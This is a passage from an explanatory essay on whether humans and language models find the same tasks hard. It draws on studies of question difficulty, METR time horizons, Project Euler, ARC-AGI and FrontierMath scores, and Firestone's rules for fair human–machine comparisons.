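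Two other studies avoid depending on a single model but have less direct measures of human difficulty. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, collected published results from more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions. They found little correlation between how hard questions were for models and measures of human difficulty such as school grade, answer length and the number of steps in a solution. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length in one set of mathematics problems and 0.49 for the number of steps in another. In a set of university-level questions, models did slightly better on those with longer answers (−0.28). But the human measures didn't consistently agree with one another either, so they can't all be good guides to what people find hard. A question with a long answer may be easy, and a question's school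 grade doesn't measure how many pupils in that grade get it wrong.

Ratings from people who know the problems seem to predict better which problems are hard for models. *RIDE* (2025) used difficulty ratings from AoPS, an American website for competition mathematics. The ratings had a correlation of −0.52 with the models' average accuracy (negative because accuracy falls as difficulty rises) and 0.34 with a difficulty score estimated from 35 models' answers. This agreement is moderate, so the ratings would often be wrong about how hard an individual problem is for a model.

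### Errors on easy items

Even if questions had the same order of difficulty for a model as for people, the model's errors might not be humanlike. A model could answer 80% of the easiest questions correctly, 50% of the medium ones and 20% of the hardest. That order matches people's, but a person who could solve a fifth of the hardest questions would rarely miss the easiest.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found this pattern in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a timetable. The researchers asked people how likely an average person was to fail, and used the answers to place all five kinds of task on one difficulty scale from 0 to 100. Rearranging "efe" into a word scored 18, and adding 24427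 and 7120 scored 35.

The models did worse on tasks that people find harder, and the correlations were high almost everywhere. But except for GPT-4 on the easier science questions, the models weren't reliable at any level of difficulty, even the lowest. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items, and hardly at all on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues mention models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail when given the prompt "Add 3913 and 92".

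This matters to anyone who decides when to check a model's work. We usually don't check the parts a competent colleague couldn't get wrong. In a second survey, people often accepted the models' wrong answers as correct. This was rare only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers may have added more difficult and sophisticated text to the training data, and that this text contributed more to the loss than the simple examples did. This explanation applies the loss-weighting argument to the choice of text, but they didn't test it. Their difficulty scores are also limited because most of the people surveyed were not experts, and the scale for four of the five tasks depended on a simple feature, such as the number of letters in an anagram.

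The models in the study date from 2020 to 2023, and none was a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar mistakes by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. These examples show that the problem persisted in later models, but because they were hand-picked, they can't show whether it had become rarer.

### How long a task takes people

The best evidence that people and models find the same tasks hard comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR timed people on tasks that mostly involved software, and gave the same tasks to 16 models released between 2019 and 2025. The models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer, and the logarithm of the human time explained about 80% of the variation in their success rates. The models also tended to succeed at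 the same tasks as one another, with an average correlation of about 0.73.

METR uses this relationship to define a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half the time. The usual method fits a curve for each model,

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how much each doubling of the time lowers the log-odds of success. The formula assumes that going from 3 minutes to 6 costs a model as much as going from 3 hours to 6.

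In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and estimated the shape of the curve from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Over most of the range, tasks that take people longer were steadily harder for the models, but between about 2 and 30 minutes difficulty barely changed. A task that takes an engineer 25 minutes was barely harder for a model than one that takes 3 minutes, while a 5-hour task was much harder than a 30-minute one.

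The range of difficulty helps explain why METR found a stronger relationship than the exams show. METR's tasks range from looking up a fact to many hours of work, and across a range that wide, people and models are almost certain to agree broadly on which tasks are harder. School competitions and entrance exams contain only questions that students can attempt in one sitting. Within that narrower range, differences between people and models account for much more of the variation, so the correlation will be lower even if nothing else has changed. Similarly, height predicts basketball ability quite well in the whole population but much less well among professional players.

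Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Copying out a telephone directory takes days but isn't hard. For 29% of METR's tasks, the researchers had too few valid human times and used an expert's value instead. Such errors would normally weaken the relationship, so they don't explain why it is so strong. The choice of tasks may help explain it, because a program can score them all, which also makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that human time is a poor guide elsewhere, since models fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds and quickly finish some jobs that would take a person extremely long.

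A study of harder mathematics found a similar trend. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 problems from a website where people combine mathematics and programming to find a single number. They tried the simplest possible rule, that a model has a constant chance of going irrecoverably wrong for each minute of human work:

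P(success) = exp(−kt)

The argument that errors add up with each token can also be applied to the time people need to solve a problem. A model that succeeds half the time on one-hour problems should then succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour problems. When Holmes and Schmitt grouped problems by human time, this rule fitted well, with a median R² of 0.92 across 22 model versions. But grouping averages out the occasional problem that people find easy and models find hard, so the fit is little evidence that the rule holds for single problems.

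They also tested a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that machines search quickly but inefficiently, so that their effort should grow faster than people's as problems get harder. In the formula

model effort = a × (human time)ᵇ

this would make b greater than 1. Holmes and Schmitt measured effort in tokens per correct answer and found b below 1 in 20 of 25 cases. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.644, so a problem that took people ten times as long cost about 4.4 times as many tokens. But they counted only problems that a model solved in at least half of its attempts. Any problem on which its search had got out of hand would probably have failed that condition.

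People and models sometimes find a problem hard for the same reason, such as a conflict between logic and common sense. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested both on such problems and found that the models tended to be less confident where people were slower. But on a card puzzle that psychologists have used since the 1960s, people did much worse than the large models and made different mistakes.

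### Puzzles for everyone and problems for experts

By contrast, models struggle with benchmarks designed to be easy for people, at least when the benchmarks first appear. The best known is ARC-AGI. In the original version, which François Chollet published in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, people can solve all of them.

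At the other extreme, FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains research-level mathematics problems that are hard even for experts.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

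In mid-2025, models did about as badly on coloured-grid puzzles that ordinary people can solve as on Tier 4 mathematics problems that few professors could solve. No person has that mix of abilities, since anyone who could solve even one Tier 4 problem in twenty would presumably solve most of the grids. By September 2026, the contrast between the two tests had almost disappeared, because GPT-6 Astra did very well on both.

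These figures come from different sources. OpenAI (2026) gives the 95.0% in its own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, while the ARC Prize Foundation measured the two ARC-AGI-3 scores itself. The FrontierMath scores are for different sets of problems. Epoch AI (2026) explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that it corrected errors affecting 42% of FrontierMath problems, which left 43 problems in the top tier instead of 50. Faulty problems may have lowered the early scores, but not nearly enough to explain a rise from 5% to almost 98%. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

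ARC-AGI-3 again had puzzles that were easy for people and hard for models. The best model score at its release was half a percent, months after models had begun to solve serious mathematics. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. A puzzle that people find easy has thus been a poor guide to what models will be unable to do a year later. But each new version of ARC-AGI included tasks that people could do and the models of the time couldn't, and tests of following lines and counting loops in pictures still do.

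### What would make a comparison fair

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 from the same day. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a game. The model was the same both times, so it is unclear which score shows what it can do.

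Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does in a particular test. Babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, which suggests they expect things to fall. They still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy. Firestone argues that researchers should likewise allow that a machine may fail a test despite having the relevant knowledge, and he draws three rules from experiments on image recognition.

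| Rule | Surprising difference | What happened under fairer conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Give the machine human limits | Changes too small for people to see made networks call a cat a dog | When the networks saw through a model of the retina, the changes needed to fool them made the cat look doglike to people as well |
| Give people the machine's limits | A network called a meaningless pattern a crossword puzzle | People who had to choose from the network's labels tended to pick the same ones |
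| Fit the task to each | As researchers cropped a picture, people's recognition collapsed suddenly and a network's declined gradually | With pieces chosen to suit the network, its recognition collapsed suddenly too |

On Firestone's view, the second ARC-AGI-3 score may be the better measure of competence, since people also remember earlier moves or write them down. But a helpful enough harness could do part of the task itself. Someone playing a game can fairly use a notebook, but not one that already contains a method for discovering the rules. The Standard harness treats all models alike, which makes it better for comparing them with one another, but not necessarily fairer for comparing them with people.

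Human performance gets less scrutiny than model performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of what people can do. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, propose standards for measuring people as carefully as machines. The people in the studies above come from very different groups.

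| Comparison | Who stands for people |
|---|---|
| METR's tasks | Software engineers, counting only the attempts that succeeded, or an expert's value |
| Project Euler | The five fastest solvers of each problem |
| AMC problems | Secondary-school students who sat the competition |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly non-experts, predicting how an average person would do |

The five fastest solvers on Project Euler are probably among the best in the world at such puzzles, so their times understate how long even other strong solvers would need. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that people can solve every game, but a group can do this as long as at least one member solves each game, even if nobody solves them all. The group's result is closer to a model's score over many attempts than over one.

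Giving people and models equal practice and time is difficult. A volunteer has a few minutes to get used to a new kind of puzzle, while a model may have trained on thousands of similar ones, or on none, and outsiders rarely know which. METR ignores how long the models take. An engineer who had to answer at a model's speed would do very badly, but so would a model trained on only as much text as an engineer has read.

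The choice of items may matter most. Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, like the visual tests, are bound to show a large gap at launch because of how their designers choose the tasks, and some of the later progress would have happened on almost any task. Exams have the opposite bias. A question that every student gets right doesn't help an examiner distinguish between them, so no medical exam asks candidates to count the letters in a word or follow a line across a page. The correlations from exams therefore leave out the kind of item on which models have most surprised people.

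Firestone also describes a difference that remained in a fairer test. Chimpanzees can't speak, but their vocal tracts might be the reason, so researchers raised one with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability itself. The models' failure on the tangled ropes is their closest parallel to this, because being able to write code didn't help them count the loops.
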